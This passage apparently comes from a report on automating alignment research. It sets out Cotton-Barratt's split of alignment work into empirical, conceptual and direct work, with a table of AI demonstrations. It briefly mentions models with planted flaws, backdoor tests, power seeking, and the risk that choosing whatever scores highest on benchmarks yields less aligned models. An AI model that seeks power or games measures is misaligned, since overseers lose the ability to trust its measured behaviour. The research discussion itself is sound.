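Epoch AI did not test alignment research, so its results don't show that models are bad at it. The agents in Anthropic's August experiment could learn from their scores. Epoch AI's tests are a better guide to alignment work without that feedback, such as planning a study or deciding which result matters. Models are also improving quickly. By October, Epoch AI had removed one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try.

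### Cotton-Barratt's three kinds of alignment work

The outside assessments suggest that AI will automate some parts of alignment research well before others. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, proposes tracking three kinds separately:

- *Empirical research* designs and runs experiments, given some idea of what the researchers are aiming for.
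- *Conceptual research* works out what to aim for, how to achieve it and how to measure it.
- *Direct alignment work* makes a particular AI system more aligned, for example by improving its training data or supervising its training.

Carlsmith had separated empirical from conceptual research. Cotton-Barratt adds engineering work and counts benchmark design as conceptual, because agents could automate the rest of an experiment without automating that step. This helps in judging the demonstrations, since people chose nearly all the measures. Cotton-Barratt explicitly classes AI feedback as direct alignment work, and the other demonstrations fit as follows.

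| Kind of work | What AI has done |
|---|---|
| Empirical | Labelled neurons (2023); investigated models with planted flaws (2025–2026); developed weak-to-strong methods (April 2026); tested fixes for ten failures (August 2026) |
| Conceptual | Very little; Arcadia's agents devised harder tests for backdoors |
| Direct | Labelled responses for training (2022–2023); criticised answers that people were rating (2024); audited models before release (2025–2026); wrote training data for Claude Opus 4.8 (August 2026) |

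The boundaries between some of these categories are unclear. The August agents ran experiments, but the purpose was to make particular models behave better. OpenAI's 2023 weak-to-strong study doesn't fit well in any category, because people did the research.

Cotton-Barratt thinks empirical alignment research needs no special push, because it requires almost the same abilities as capabilities research, which companies are already automating. METR's estimate makes this more believable. The priority would then be work that helps people use the resulting experiments well, especially better measures of alignment. Conceptual research is harder to automate, but Cotton-Barratt argues that a system that did it well could do most of the remaining work.

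Direct work could in principle make a system safe without that understanding, but developers would struggle to be confident that it had worked, and the old methods might fail on each new generation of systems. Cotton-Barratt also warns that people may be better at designing good training than at measuring its results. In that case, choosing whatever scores highest could produce a less aligned model than following their best judgment. In a small example from Anthropic's August study, the "surprising" method for reducing power seeking improved behaviour in the audit without raising the benchmark score, so a developer who looked only at the benchmark would have had no reason to choose it.
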